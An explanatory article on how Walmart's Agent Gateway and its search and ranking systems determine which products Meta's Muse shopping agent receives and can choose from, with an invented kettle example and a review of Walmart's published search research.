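# How Walmart determines which products Meta's Muse shopping agent can choose from

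## What Muse, Walmart's Agent Gateway and the December report are

Muse is an artificial intelligence (AI) agent from Meta, the parent company of Facebook and Instagram. It carries out everyday tasks for its user, including shopping. Muse can shop at Walmart through the retailer's Agent Gateway, a technical connection for approved outside agents. When it does, Walmart's systems determine which products Muse can choose from, and neither shoppers nor sellers can see how those systems rank the products. This applies only to purchases at Walmart, not to what Muse does on the rest of the web.

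Slobodan Manic, a columnist for the trade publication Search Engine Journal, drew attention to the arrangement on December 3, 2026. When a shopper asks for running shoes, Muse picks a pair from a list that Walmart's system sends back, not from everything Walmart sells. This is easy to miss because Muse appears to do all the choosing. If the best pair for that shopper isn't on the list, Muse can't pick it unless a second search happens to return it.

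### What a shopping agent does

A shopping agent is an AI program that searches for products, compares them and can buy on a person's behalf. If someone asks a chatbot that only recommends products for a good coffee grinder, it suggests some and gives reasons, but the person still has to open a store's site, check the price and pay. An agent can take those steps itself. *Walmart launches tools for AI agents to shop for customers* (2026), a story from the news agency AFP in The Straits Times, similarly describes agents as carrying out tasks with several steps, "rather than only answering questions as chatbots do".

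Ortutay (2026), in *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*, compares an agent at its most basic to an ordinary computer program that executes a job, such as launching an application. An agent also has a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, which lets it look up what it needs and finish a task for which nobody wrote out the steps. In Ortutay's example, a chatbot helps word an email reply, while an agent could in theory receive a coworker's email, work out what the user would want to say and send the answer.

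Delegation also changes what the shopper sees. Someone reading a page of search results can scroll past the first row, notice that a listing is an advertisement, or sort by price, but a shopper who uses an agent mostly sees what the agent brings back. Whatever shapes the agent's options therefore matters more than it would if the shopper were also looking through the results.

The two kinds of program have become harder to tell apart, though. In January 2026, Fortune (2026) reported on an arrangement that let customers fill a basket with Walmart goods and pay inside Gemini, Google's chatbot, with Walmart handling the orders. The first version left out fresh and frozen items and everything from marketplace sellers, the outside businesses that sell through Walmart's site. Those goods were excluded before Gemini evaluated any products. This is a cruder filter than a ranking, but it has the same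 effect on sellers whose goods it removes.

### Muse

Meta launched Muse in the United States on September 8, 2026, for people aged 18 and over. Users message it as they would another person, in the Muse app or in WhatsApp. By October 21 it had also reached Canada, and The Straits Times reported more than 10 million downloads, citing an analysis by Sensor Tower. That figure doesn't show how many people use Muse or shop with it. Meta extended Muse to the European Union on December 7. Meta's *Meet Muse* (2026) offers, as examples for the new market, booking a ski weekend in the French Alps and tracking down in Milan the clothes from a user's saved Instagram videos.

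*Meta launches Muse AI assistant* (Albergotti, 2026) describes Muse as a computer on Meta's servers that connects to a person's email, calendar or health information and can control them on command. According to Meta's press release, *Introducing Muse*, each user's Muse runs on its own virtual machine, a walled-off computer in the cloud, with its own web browser. It can fill out forms and negotiate. It keeps working after the user closes the app, and returns to the user when something changes or when it needs approval. Most of the examples in the release have little to do with stores, such as selling a car for more money, getting a bill lowered and adjusting a training plan. Others are closer to shopping, such as turning a recipe video into a grocery list.

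Meta nonetheless built Muse to be able to buy things anywhere on the web. According to Meta, Muse can pay with Link, a digital wallet from the payments company Stripe, which generates a single-use card number to hide the real one. Muse checks with the user before it makes a purchase. A second agent, Sentinel, runs on the same machine and must approve everything Muse does before it reaches the internet. This is all Meta's own account, but it establishes that Muse has a browser and a means of payment, so Muse doesn't need a special connection to buy from a store that lets it in.

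Sataua (2026) reported in *Meta's new AI can shop, choose and check out* that most consumers say they do not trust AI enough to let it spend their money.

The name causes some confusion because Meta uses "Muse" alone for the agent and "Muse" followed by a second word for a family of AI models. *Meta tackles agentic AI with the launch of Muse* (Schenck, 2026) lists two models released earlier in 2026, Muse Glimmer and Muse Spark. The agent ran on Muse Spark at launch.

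### From the launch to the column

Walmart had announced a partnership with Meta's Muse agent by late September, according to *Walmart впроваджує агентську комерцію, запускаючи власний Agent Gateway* (Сизов, 2026), an article on the Ukrainian site InternetUA. Amazon blocked Muse from its store the same month. Within weeks of Muse's launch, the two largest American retailers had therefore taken opposite positions on whether outside agents should be able to buy from them.

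On October 21, Walmart's *Making It Possible for Agents to Shop on Behalf of Customers* (2026) introduced the Agent Gateway, Agent Profiles and a set of terms for AI agents. An Agent Profile is the part of a customer's account that holds one agent's permissions, spending limit and orders. John Furner, Walmart's chief executive, presented the plans the same day at a business summit in San Francisco.

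*Walmart lets AI agents buy within customer-set limits* (Rijo, 2026), the fullest account of the announcement, quotes Walmart on two problems with how agents had shopped until then. First, agents signed in with the customer's own credentials, so a household looking at its order history could not tell which items a person had picked and which an agent had. Second, agents used a web browser to follow steps that Walmart had designed for people, which was slow and error-prone, and they sometimes got stuck.

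The gateway deals with the second problem by letting approved agents bypass the website. They search Walmart's catalog and place orders directly through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets AI agents use another company's tools and data. MediaPost's *Walmart Defines Agent Shopping In Move Toward AI-Driven Retail* (2026) adds that the gateway and the terms extend to Walmart's marketplace, so they also affect outside sellers. At first, Walmart invited developers to apply to what its sign-up page described as an early, invitation-only program.

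Walmart presented all this as a matter of convenience, security and customer control, and there is no reason to doubt that these were among its reasons. An agent that clicks through a website can get stuck on a pop-up, and customers want to know about a program's purchases before it makes them. But using the gateway also changes the information an agent receives. In a browser, an agent works from roughly the page a person would see, including its filters and labels, while on the gateway it works from whatever data Walmart's system sends. When describing its integrations with ChatGPT and Gemini, Walmart said it wanted a system in which customers keep their choice and "retailers maintain control of their experiences". That phrase is too general to establish anything about ranking, but it does suggest that Walmart planned from the start to control what happens inside its store.

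Tom's Guide's *Walmart now lets Meta Muse AI do your Black Friday shopping* reported the new connection on November 25, two days before Black Friday. According to *ШІ агент Muse взявся обслуговувати Чорну п'ятницю Walmart* (Сизов, 2026), a customer opens the Muse app, signs in to a Walmart account and returns to the conversation. The customer can then ask Muse to find an item, compare several or look for deals without visiting Walmart's site. The service runs on the Agent Gateway, which Walmart plans to open to more developers and AI platforms, so Muse may become one of several agents that receive their options this way.

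Manic's column appeared eight days after the Tom's Guide article. On the same day, International Business Times' *How America's Biggest Retailers Are Handling AI Agents* (2026) described the contest over who controls the checkout as unsettled.

### The column of December 3

*Your AI Shopping Assistant Chooses From What The Store Hands It* (Manic, 2026) first appeared on No Hacks, the author's own site, and then in Search Engine Journal. The journal's readers work in search engine optimization, which means getting pages and products to appear high in search results. They need some idea of what moves a listing up or down, so a ranking that nobody outside can observe is a practical problem for them. The piece takes about four minutes to read and is one writer's commentary, with no official standing.

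Manic claims that Walmart decides which products Muse can choose from, and that shoppers and sellers can't see how that list is ranked. The two claims need separate treatment because the evidence for each is different in kind.

Descriptions of the service support Manic's claim that Walmart decides which products Muse can choose from. According to Сизов, Muse passes the customer's request to Walmart, which returns matching products and helps build the cart. If requests do travel this way, the claim is almost true by definition, since Muse cannot pick a product it never receives. Walmart can decide the options through a search system that answers queries, without anyone drawing up a list for each shopper. But this does not mean that Walmart decides what the shopper buys. How much its control over the options matters depends partly on how many products it returns. With thirty kettles to choose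 from, Muse's way of comparing them could matter more than Walmart's ranking, whereas with only three, most of the decision has been made before Muse starts. It also depends on whether Muse can search again with different words when the results look poor.

The claim about visibility is harder to prove because it is about something missing. Walmart could refute it at any time by publishing its ranking rules for agents. Shoppers do get some records of what the agent did. Rijo notes that an agent's purchases will appear separately from the customer's own, and Meta promises users a complete audit trail of their Muse's actions. But even if that trail included every product Walmart returned, it would not explain why Walmart returned those products or put them in that order. Sellers have even less information, since they can't see the customer's conversation and have no obvious way to learn that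 Muse considered a rival's product and never received theirs.

Neither claim implies that Walmart favors its own goods or sells places on the list to advertisers. Outsiders have no way to check whether a hidden ranking is good, but it may be, and Walmart has an obvious interest in listing products that people will keep.

*Meta's shopping agent must fill its top 5 picks with well-known merchants* (Rijo, 2026) describes a file of shopping instructions for Muse. When Muse searches the open web, the file limits it to three stores per request and requires the top five products to come from well-known merchants. If the file is genuine and current, the same complaint from a small shop on the open web would be about Meta's instructions, not Walmart's ranking.

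That is quite uncertain. The file comes from Profound, a company that sells software for tracking how agents treat brands. Profound says it extracted the file from Muse on September 25 and cautions that Meta may have changed it since. *Meta Muse shortlist rules compress discovery* (Neely, 2026) therefore treats the details as provisional but takes the general design seriously. Neely argues that smaller brands used to worry about their place on a results page, and now have to worry about whether they enter the agent's set of candidates at all. A brand that is left out "never learns it lost". Manic makes much the same point about Walmart, except that there the retailer decides what is left out. Neely adds that the reporting does not explain how Muse chooses its three stores on the open web.

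## How a shopping request passes from Muse to Walmart and back

Suppose a customer tells Muse, "Find me a quiet kettle under $40." Meta's software interprets the request, Walmart's software searches for products, Meta's software picks one, and Walmart takes the order. Each company has information that the other doesn't receive. Walmart has a record of what the customer has bought there, while Muse may have a record of an earlier conversation in which the customer mentioned that a baby sleeps next to the kitchen.

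### Signing in

Muse first needs Walmart's permission to connect to its systems. In an October 21 report carried by KSL.com, Reuters listed Muse, ChatGPT and Gemini among the assistants that could connect through the Agent Gateway to the systems of Walmart and its membership warehouse chain, Sam's Club. Jamaica Observer's *Walmart welcomes AI shopping agents* (2026) also gave Muse as its example of an agent that Walmart would admit. But the gateway was then an invitation-only beta, according to EconoTimes' *Walmart Prepares AI Shopping Gateway With Customer Purchase Controls* (2026). Muse was connected by November 25, when Tom's Guide reported on the connection. It isn't clear whether other developers still need an invitation.

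The customer then links the two accounts by signing in to Walmart from the Muse app. Any Walmart account works, even one without a paid Walmart+ membership.

At this point Walmart probably gives Muse a token, a digital key that lets a program act in an account without the password. This is inferred from how websites usually handle this kind of link. The store checks the password itself, issues the token and can cancel it later, which fits Walmart's promise that customers can revoke an agent's access at any time.

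### Wording the search

Meta's software then uses the language model inside Muse to turn the customer's sentence into a search, and the wording of that search affects which products Walmart returns. "Quiet kettle" could become "quiet electric kettle", "low-noise kettle" or, if the model will assess noise later, just "kettle". If the customer wanted a stovetop kettle without a whistle, a search for "quiet electric kettle" would return the wrong products, however well Walmart ranked them.

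Muse may also add details that the customer didn't mention in the current request. Walmart (2025) wrote that to get more out of shopping agents, customers would have to train them with budgets, brand preferences, sizes, colors and preferred store locations, and give them feedback over time. Anything Muse learns this way reaches Walmart only if Muse includes it in a query. Muse can still apply a preference it left out, such as the color red, to the products Walmart returns.

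The number of kettles Muse can compare can depend on which company applies the price limit. If Walmart's search tool has a field for a maximum price, Walmart can leave out kettles over $40 before it selects which ones to return. Without that field, Muse has to remove them afterward. If six of ten returned kettles cost more than $40, Muse has only four left to compare, even if Walmart sells dozens within the limit.

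### The call to the gateway

The query reaches Walmart through MCP. Anthropic released the protocol in 2024 so that developers wouldn't have to write a separate connection for every pairing of an AI system and a data source. A company that wants agents to use its systems runs an MCP server. When an agent connects, it can get a list of tools from the server. Tools are operations the agent can request, such as searching a catalog or adding an item to a cart. Each tool has a name, a description in ordinary language and a set of fields. The agent's language model reads the descriptions, picks a tool and fills in the fields. The server carries out the operation and returns the result.

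Walmart also uses MCP in the software its own staff use. Walmart's *From models to agents* says that MCP handles "discovery and access" there, while a second protocol, A2A, handles how agents delegate work to each other. Discovery matters for shopping too, because an agent learns from the server what it can do there. Walmart writes the list of tools for its gateway, and Muse can't request an operation that isn't on the list.

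The exchange below is invented. It shows the general form of a search through MCP, without the technical wrapping, and is not Walmart's actual tool. Muse's call might contain these fields:

```
tool:       search_products
query:      quiet electric kettle
max_price:  40
count:      4
```

Sentinel, Meta's second agent, has to approve the call before it leaves Muse's machine. Walmart's server then runs the search and might return this:

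| Position | Product | Price | Rating | Delivery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Kettle A, "quiet boil", 1.7 liters | $34.96 | 4.4 | Tomorrow |
| 2 | Kettle B, stainless steel, 1.5 liters | $27.50 | 4.6 | Tomorrow |
| 3 | Kettle C, glass, 1.7 liters | $38.00 | 4.1 | In three days |
| 4 | Kettle D, double-walled, 1.2 liters | $39.99 | 4.7 | In two days |

Walmart alone chooses the four kettles in the reply and their order, using the ranking described in the next section. This kind of reply is the list Manic wrote about.

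### What Muse can and can't see

A language model works from the text it is given. The software that runs Muse adds Walmart's reply to that text. The model receives nothing else from the catalog, so it has no access to the other kettles that Walmart's search considered.

In this example, the customer cares most about noise, but the reply has no field for it. Kettle A has "quiet boil" in its name, which may be accurate or may only be the seller's description. Kettle D could be quieter, since double walls can muffle sound, but Muse would have to guess that from general knowledge. If a fifth kettle were quieter than all of these and cost $31, Muse couldn't learn that from the reply. A count of all the matching products would at least show Muse how many were left out.

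A store can include a kettle's noise level only if it has that information, so a seller who has never recorded it can't expect an agent to find the kettle for someone who wants a quiet one. PYMNTS's *Walmart and Home Depot Set the Rules for AI Shoppers* (2026) cites a finding by the outlet's research arm that only 15% of merchants have product data ready for agents to read. That figure is for merchants in general and may not hold for those on Walmart's site.

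After the first reply, Muse can search again with different words, or ask for kettles under $25 and then for those between $25 and $40. These searches may return kettles that the first one left out. Muse can search by price band only if the tool has a field for the minimum price, and it can get a second page of results only if the tool lets it request one. Walmart could also cap the number of searches an agent makes.

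Muse could also rely less on Walmart's tool by using its own browser to read kettle reviews elsewhere on the web, choosing a model, and then searching Walmart for it by name. Walmart would still control whether that kettle appeared in the results, but its ranking would affect the choice much less than in a search for "quiet electric kettle". It isn't clear whether Muse does this when it shops at Walmart.

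Much therefore depends on the details of the real tool, which the reporting on the gateway doesn't establish. EconoTimes and *Walmart lets AI agents shop for customers* (Sunil, 2026) both give Walmart's rules on access, payment and privacy, but neither reports how many products a reply contains, which filters an agent can use, what information comes with each product, or whether an agent can ask for more results. Developers in the beta must know at least some of this, because they couldn't build a working connection otherwise. An invited developer could count the products in a reply, for example, but couldn't tell from the reply why Walmart had ranked one kettle above another.

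### From the choice to the order

Once the reply arrives, Meta's Muse compares the kettles and suggests one or more to the customer, or puts one in the cart if the customer asked it to buy. It doesn't need to send anything to Walmart while it compares them. When Muse adds Kettle A to the cart, Walmart learns that Muse chose it, but may not learn why Muse passed over Kettle B or that a sleeping baby affected the choice.

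Muse specifies which kettle to put in the cart, while Walmart's systems hold the current stock, delivery times and final price. According to EconoTimes, agents get the same prices as people, and Walmart shows any offers and fees before the purchase. Fees could still push the total over the customer's limit. A $38 kettle with a $6 delivery fee costs $44, so if the customer's $40 limit included delivery, Muse or the customer would have to catch the excess before buying.

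The customer then approves the order, unless they have already authorized Muse to spend up to a set amount. Walmart takes the payment. Its rules prevent agents from seeing card details or changing the payment method, so Walmart presumably charges a method the customer has already saved in the account. On other sites, Muse can pay through Link. According to AiSeek's *Walmart opens Black Friday shopping through Meta’s Muse AI agent* (2026), a digest of other outlets' reporting, Muse buys through the customer's Agent Profile, which records the kettle as Muse's purchase. If Muse orders the wrong one, the customer can use Walmart's returns process.

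### The same search on Walmart's website

An agent can also shop by using the ordinary website. It opens the search page in a browser, reads the text or a screenshot, then clicks and types much as a person would.

To find the kettle, it could sort the results by price, filter them by brand or rating, and continue to the second and third pages. If each page showed forty kettles, three pages would give it 120 to consider, compared with four in the invented reply. It could also open a product's page and search the reviews for complaints about noise. The reviews might be the most useful part of the site here, because buyers mention that a kettle is loud even when the seller doesn't.

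On the website, Walmart still decides which products come first and which filters exist, and an agent trying to finish quickly may never look beyond the first screen. But the agent can sort the results and see more of them using the same buttons people use. On the gateway, it can do these things only if Walmart includes them in a tool.

MCP allows Walmart to do that. A search tool could offer sorting, further pages and full reviews, and it could give the noise level in decibels, which an agent on the website might have to look for in a long description. Such a tool would let Muse compare more kettles, and do it faster, than a browser would. The gateway limits the information Muse gets only if Walmart's tools return less than its website shows.

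### Why Walmart prefers the gateway

Walmart's main practical reasons for using the gateway are speed and fewer errors. An agent sends one call and gets back data in a predictable form, so it doesn't have to wait for pages to load or work out which number on a page is the price.

Privacy is another reason. An agent signed in to the website as the customer may be able to open any page the customer can, including past orders. Walmart says the gateway lets an agent benefit from that history without reading it. In the example Sunil quotes, a customer tends to buy sourdough bread or a particular brand of milk, and Walmart helps the agent find those items without sharing the customer's broader shopping history.

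This protects the customer's history from Meta, but it also means that Walmart's search can use information Muse doesn't have. When a certain brand of milk comes first, Muse may not be able to tell whether the customer usually buys it or Walmart put it there for another reason. A customer who wanted to switch to a cheaper brand would need to tell Muse. The protection is also incomplete, because after a few grocery orders Muse could work out the customer's usual milk from the purchases it has made. The customer relies on Meta to protect that information, and Meta says, according to AiSeek, that it doesn't share a user's Muse machine with its advertising system.

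The gateway also makes Walmart's rules easier to enforce. Walmart's *Designing Governable Agents* argues that software should be able to read and enforce rules about what an agent can do and what data it can touch, and that these rules should accompany every use of a tool. The article calls MCP a meaningful step forward but says the protocol binds too tightly in places. If Walmart applied this thinking to shopping, it could keep Muse away from old orders by offering no tool that returns them, rather than trusting Muse to avoid them.

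For the same reason, Walmart needs to know which agent it is dealing with. Sunil reports that Amazon said in September that Muse had not identified itself while browsing Amazon's site. Home Depot will admit only agents that identify themselves and the customer they act for, and according to PYMNTS it is in talks with Meta about how Muse should do so. On the gateway, Walmart can tie each agent to a customer's Agent Profile, so it can block an agent that breaks the rules without guessing which visitors to its website are programs.

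### Whether Muse can still use the website

Muse has a browser, so in principle it could leave the gateway and look through Walmart's site. It is unclear whether Walmart's terms for AI agents, introduced along with the gateway, allow this. Under the conduct rules that Sunil reports, agents "must not take actions beyond what the shopper intends", may not change the payment method, and may access only the information they need for the task. An agent could follow all of these rules in a browser, but they don't give it permission to use one, and the terms could include a separate requirement to use the gateway.

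Other descriptions of the terms don't settle whether agents must use the gateway. MediaPost describes the terms as covering shopping across Walmart's websites and marketplace. That could mean that Walmart expects agents to use its ordinary pages, or only that the terms apply to Sam's Club as well as Walmart. Walmart also promotes the gateway as easier for agents than the website, which suggests that it still permits them to use the website. This is weak evidence, since a company can promote a new route as more convenient and still close the old one.

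It is just as uncertain whether Muse browses Walmart's site. The service that Tom's Guide reported in November runs through the gateway, and a customer who has signed in that way has no obvious reason to send Muse to the website. Amazon's complaint is evidence that Muse was browsing at least one large store in September, so it could probably browse Walmart's site too if Walmart didn't stop it.

If the gateway returns four unpromising kettles and Muse can browse Walmart's website, it can sort, filter and read reviews there before it chooses. If Walmart blocks agents from browsing, or Muse never tries to, Muse can find only the Walmart products that the gateway's tools return.

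## How Walmart's search decides which products are returned

To answer a search for a quiet kettle, Walmart's software has to narrow hundreds of millions of products to the few that Muse will compare. Walmart's engineers have published detailed papers on how this works on the company's website, but Walmart has disclosed far less about the gateway. The papers are therefore good evidence of how Walmart ranks products for people, but much weaker evidence of how it ranks them for Muse.

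### Narrowing the catalog in stages

A search engine can't compare every product closely with a query in the fraction of a second that a shopper will wait, so it starts with a rough check of the whole catalog, then applies slower, more accurate methods to the products that remain. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) gives typical figures for these stages. The first cuts millions of products to about 1,000, and the second cuts those to about 50. The last stage ranks the 50, which takes 10 to 50 milliseconds. These figures describe search engines in general, and Walmart's may differ.

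A product that fails an early stage never reaches the later ones. If the first stage leaves out a quiet kettle, the kettle won't appear in the results, even if the last stage is very good at identifying quiet kettles.

Walmart's engineers divide search into retrieval, which finds candidates, and re-ranking, which puts them in order. Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) explain why the two stages need different models in *Knowledge Distillation for Enhancing Walmart E-commerce Search Relevance Using Large Language Models*. For retrieval, software converts the text of each product into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning, and stores it in advance. When a query arrives, the software converts it into an embedding too and finds the products with the closest embeddings.

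Re-ranking uses a cross-encoder, a model that processes the query and one product's text together. This makes it more accurate because it can account for how the words in one affect the meaning of the other. But it has to run separately for every pair of query and product, so it is practical only after retrieval has shortened the list.

### How the website finds candidates

The newest detailed account of the retrieval stage is *Scaling and Stabilizing Large-Scale Embedding-Based Retrieval* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which eleven current and former Walmart engineers published in July. It describes a system that now handles live searches on Walmart's site.

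The system builds each product's embedding from its title, product type, brand, color, and intended age group and gender. It doesn't use price, reviews, delivery time or the longer product description. If a seller mentions only in the description that a kettle is quiet, that sentence doesn't affect the kettle's embedding. Walmart may also find candidates in other ways, such as by matching words, so the search could still return the kettle.

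To train the model, the engineers took 4 million anonymized queries that had each led to at least one order within a year. For each query they collected up to 300 products that Walmart had shown to customers, which gave them about 900 million pairs of queries and products. Training then reduced two kinds of error, to which the engineers gave equal weight:

```
training error = 0.5 × engagement error + 0.5 × relevance error
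```

Relevance is how well a product matches the query, and engagement is how customers have responded to it. Past shoppers' behavior therefore affects which products become candidates, before re-ranking begins. This could put new products at a disadvantage, since a kettle Walmart has never shown anyone has no engagement for the model to learn from. The kettle can still become a candidate if its text matches the query well.

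The engineers made three main changes to the previous system. First, they trained the model on wrong answers that were harder to recognize. Earlier training had relied on obvious mismatches, such as a product of the wrong type. The new training included products that look right but aren't, such as a 65-inch Samsung television for someone who asked for a 32-inch LG. To find these, the engineers took the previous model's top results and used a cross-encoder to identify the ones that didn't fit the search.

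Second, they gave the model more wrong answers at each training step. They trained it on eight processors, each of which had previously compared queries only with products in its own batch. Sharing products across all eight enlarged the pool from 72 products to 576.

The third change was a larger model. A new model starts without what the old one learned over several generations, such as how what people mean by a word changes with the season, so the engineers first trained the new model to imitate the old one's scores.

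They compared the finished system with the previous one in several ways:

| Measure | Change from the previous system |
|---|---|
| Share of all exact matches that appear in the top 20, in a test catalog of 3.6 million products | +4.00% |
| Share of the top 20 that are exact matches, in a test catalog of 200 million products | +2.01% |
| Quality of the top five results, as rated by professional reviewers, with more credit for good products near the top | +7.34% |
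| Gross revenue in a live test with customers | +0.50% |

If the new model had no effect on revenue, a gain this large would occur by chance about 3% of the time. The reviewers' ratings and revenue both rose, so in this case Walmart earned more by returning products that matched the query better.

Most of the improvement in the first two rows came from newer training data rather than the new design. Training the old model on more recent data alone raised the first measure by 2.67% and the second by 1.60%. Walmart's results can therefore change noticeably when its model is retrained on newer shopping data, even if nobody has changed the rules.

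The new system also changed the top ten results for 20.85% of search traffic. On a website, a product that drops from ninth place to twelfth loses some attention. If the gateway uses this system and sends agents short lists, the same drop could remove the product from Muse's options.

The paper reports only how much the search improved over the earlier system, and a 4% gain doesn't show how often the search still misses an exact match. An exact match for "electric kettle" also may not be the best kettle for the person who asked.

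### How the website puts candidates in order

Re-ranking starts from relevance, which Walmart's reviewers grade from 0 to 4 based on how well a product fits a query. For the query "apple iphone 14 pro max", that phone is a perfect match. The iPhone 14 Pro is a partial match because one attribute is wrong, and a case for the right phone counts as irrelevant even though its title names that model.

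Shang and colleagues used such grades to train a large language model with 7 billion parameters. It was too slow for live searches, so they had it grade a much larger set of products from Walmart's search logs, and trained a small cross-encoder to reproduce the differences between the large model's scores. With enough of this data, the small model did as well as the large one. The large model also read product descriptions, which the engineers left out of the small model's input to save time.

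In October 2024, Walmart began using the small model for rare searches, known as tail queries. The model's score influenced the ranking of those results more than any other input. This may matter for Muse because agents probably send more unusual queries than people do. A person might type "kettle", while an agent that knows about the baby could send "quiet electric kettle 1 liter soft-close lid". Few customers will have searched for exactly that, so Walmart has little past behavior to use and the text of the listing counts for more. A little-known kettle with an accurate title might rank higher in such a search than in one for "kettle".

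For common searches, Walmart has far more customer behavior to learn from. *Towards More Relevant Product Search Ranking Via Large Language Models* (Liu, Singh and colleagues, 2024) divides the relevance that Walmart's ranking should capture into one part based on a product's content and another based on customers' engagement with it, because product search has no agreed standard of correct ranking. If two kettles both match a query perfectly, Walmart has to use something other than the query to decide which comes first, and it can put either one first without misjudging relevance.

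Engagement also affects how Walmart judges a new ranking. In *Semantic Retrieval at Walmart* (2024), which describes an earlier system, engineers mixed results from the old and new rankings and tracked which ones customers added to their carts. People's responses to a page of results may be a poor guide to what an agent needs, since Muse doesn't look at product photos the way a shopper does and may want a detail that most shoppers ignore.

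### Reordering products by other aims

Stores can also rank relevant products by what a sale would bring them. *DCEO* (2026), a paper on e-commerce search in general, gives a formula for combining several predictions about a product into one score. With three predictions it looks like this:

```
score = a × log(chance of a click)
      + b × log(chance of a purchase)
      + c × log(value of the sale)
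```

The store sets the weights a, b and c, then lists the products from the highest score to the lowest. Suppose a search finds one kettle at $30, which a customer has a 5% chance of buying, and another at $40, with a 4% chance. If only the chance of a purchase counts, the $30 kettle comes first. If the value of the sale counts equally, the order depends on the chance multiplied by the price, which is 1.50 for the $30 kettle and 1.60 for the $40 one, so the $40 kettle comes first.

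Both kettles are unchanged and still relevant, but their order changed because the store gave weight to the value of the sale. According to *DCEO*, adding a prediction to the formula in practice increases the action it predicts, so a store can use the weights to get more of the actions it wants.

It isn't publicly known whether Walmart uses a formula like this or what weights it would give each aim. The live test by Yang and colleagues shows that Walmart's engineers check how a search change affects revenue. This is weak evidence of such a formula, because almost any store would check revenue before releasing a change, even one that ranked products only by relevance.

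Finally, Walmart's search shortens the list, which matters more on the gateway than on the website if Muse can't request a second page.

### What Walmart tells sellers about its website

Walmart's advice to marketplace sellers covers several factors that don't appear in the retrieval model. Walmart gives each listing a quality score that reflects its title, description, images, product details and customer reviews. Sellers also do better if their price is competitive, the product is in stock and delivery is fast. Walmart separately tracks seller performance, including how often sellers deliver on time and cancel orders. It tells sellers that improving in these areas can make their products more visible in search.

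Walmart presumably applies these factors after retrieval, since the embeddings in the 2026 system don't contain them. It doesn't tell sellers how much each factor counts in a given search, so a seller may know that faster delivery helps but be unable to work out how many places it would move a kettle up.

Delivery and stock also depend on where the customer lives. A kettle in a warehouse near Dallas may take one day to reach a customer in Texas and four days to reach one in Maine. Two customers could therefore get different results for the same search, even if Walmart knew nothing else about them.

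When several sellers offer the same kettle, Walmart's site features one seller's offer on the product page, and the others are harder to find. A seller can therefore lose the sale even when the search returns the product. It isn't clear whether the gateway sends Muse every offer for a product or only the featured one.

All of this guidance is for selling on the website, so a seller who uses it to improve a listing can't be sure the changes will have the same effect on the gateway. A retailer could reasonably want the same qualities in products it returns to agents, since late deliveries annoy customers however they order.

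### Sponsored products on the website

Walmart also sells places in its search results. Through Walmart Connect, its advertising business, a brand or marketplace seller can bid to have a product appear when customers search for particular words. The product appears among the ordinary results, labeled as sponsored, and the advertiser pays when a customer clicks on it. If sponsored kettles take the first two places, the kettle that would have come first appears third.

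Walmart reported about $4.4 billion in advertising revenue worldwide for the fiscal year that ended in January 2025, less than 1% of its total revenue. Advertising accounts for a larger share of its profit than of its revenue, because showing an ad costs much less than buying, storing and delivering a product.

Ads on Walmart's site go through their own retrieval stage, then ranking and bidding. Engineers put considerable effort into making the retrieved ads relevant, partly because Walmart earns nothing from an ad that nobody clicks. *Unified Supervision for Walmart's Sponsored Search Retrieval* (2026) tested a new retrieval model on 30,303 queries. The model raised the share of relevant products in the top 25 from 79.4% to 87.7%. Nearly all of the gain came from training on relevance, and adding customer engagement data contributed little. These products were candidates for ads, and customers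 would have seen only some of them.

The test suggests that a sponsored kettle will usually be at least roughly the right kind of kettle, but not that it is a better buy than the one it displaced. The live test in *Scaling Dense Retrieval with LLM-Annotated Training Data* (2026) focused more on commercial results. For two weeks, Walmart randomly divided its customers between an old and a new ad retrieval system, each of which handled tens of millions of ad requests. The engineers compared ad spending, how often customers clicked and then bought, and the revenue from each click. Purchases are some evidence that customers liked what they found, but none of these measures would show whether a customer had missed a better product.

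Advertising could also affect which query Walmart runs. *Next-Gen Sponsored Search* (2026) describes a system that uses generative AI to rewrite a customer's query to fit the products in stock and the current advertising campaigns. The system is meant to reduce the number of searches that return nothing and to increase ad revenue. The paper reports promising early results, but the live test had not yet taken place. Rewriting could help shoppers whose exact wording finds nothing, but it could also match sponsored products to queries that shoppers never typed.

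### What is known about ranking on the gateway

The simplest design for Walmart would be to connect the gateway to its existing search. A second search engine for the same catalog would be expensive to build and maintain. If Walmart reused its existing search, most of the engineers' findings would also apply to Muse. Even then, Walmart could add a last step for agents only, such as a limit of ten products or a rule that excludes items with poor product data.

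Walmart doesn't always give outside assistants direct access to its search. In Constellation Research's *Walmart's agentic commerce vision*, a Walmart executive says that Google's Gemini calls on Walmart's own shopping agent, which then helps the customer inside Gemini. This means a second AI system is between the search results and Gemini. Muse searches through the gateway, so this isn't evidence about Muse, but assistants may not all receive the same list of products.

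Walmart doesn't appear to have published anything on whether paid placement affects the lists it sends to agents. EconoTimes's account of the gateway's rules doesn't mention advertising. Nothing public shows whether Walmart leaves sponsored products out of the lists, includes them with a label, or lets payment influence the order without a label.

Walmart has a financial reason to bring advertising to the gateway, since it can't sell places on a results page for orders that move there from the website. But advertisers on the website pay for clicks, and Muse doesn't click on anything when it reads a reply from the gateway. Walmart would have to charge for something else, such as an appearance in the list or a completed order. Hari Vasudev, the technology chief of Walmart's US business, seemed to anticipate the problem more than a year before Muse was connected, when he told Bousquette (2025),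 in *Walmart Is Preparing to Welcome Its Next Customer*, that "Advertising will have to evolve." His remark shows that Walmart was thinking about ads for agents, but not what it decided.

Walmart has promised to show agents the same prices, saying "We price products, not people," according to EconoTimes. The promise covers the price of each product, not which products an agent receives, so Walmart could keep it while returning cheap kettles to one customer and expensive ones to another.

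### Ranking by what a customer has bought before

Walmart has for years used customers' histories to interpret their requests on its own services. Walmart's *Text to Shop* (2022) introduced a service that let customers order by text message. It was linked to their accounts and could identify the items they usually ordered, so someone who texted "milk" didn't need to name the brand. The AI search that Walmart (2024) added to its shopping app uses the query, the rest of the shopping session and the products the customer has engaged with to infer what the customer wants.

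Personalizing a page can affect what people do on that page much more than what they buy overall. *A Real-Time Whole Page Personalization Framework for E-Commerce* (2020) reports a test on Walmart's online grocery homepage, which showed customers ten rows of products. Arranging the rows for each customer, rather than in one fixed order for everybody, raised the number of items added to carts from the homepage by 17.79% per visitor, but raised total online orders by only 0.07%. Perhaps most customers would have found the same groceries elsewhere on the site. The test covered a homepage rather than search, and a Muse customer who never opens the site has fewer other places to find products.

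Walmart hasn't explained how the gateway lets an agent find a customer's familiar items without seeing the wider purchase history. The most natural way would be for Walmart itself to use that history to move familiar products up the tailored list before sending it to Muse.

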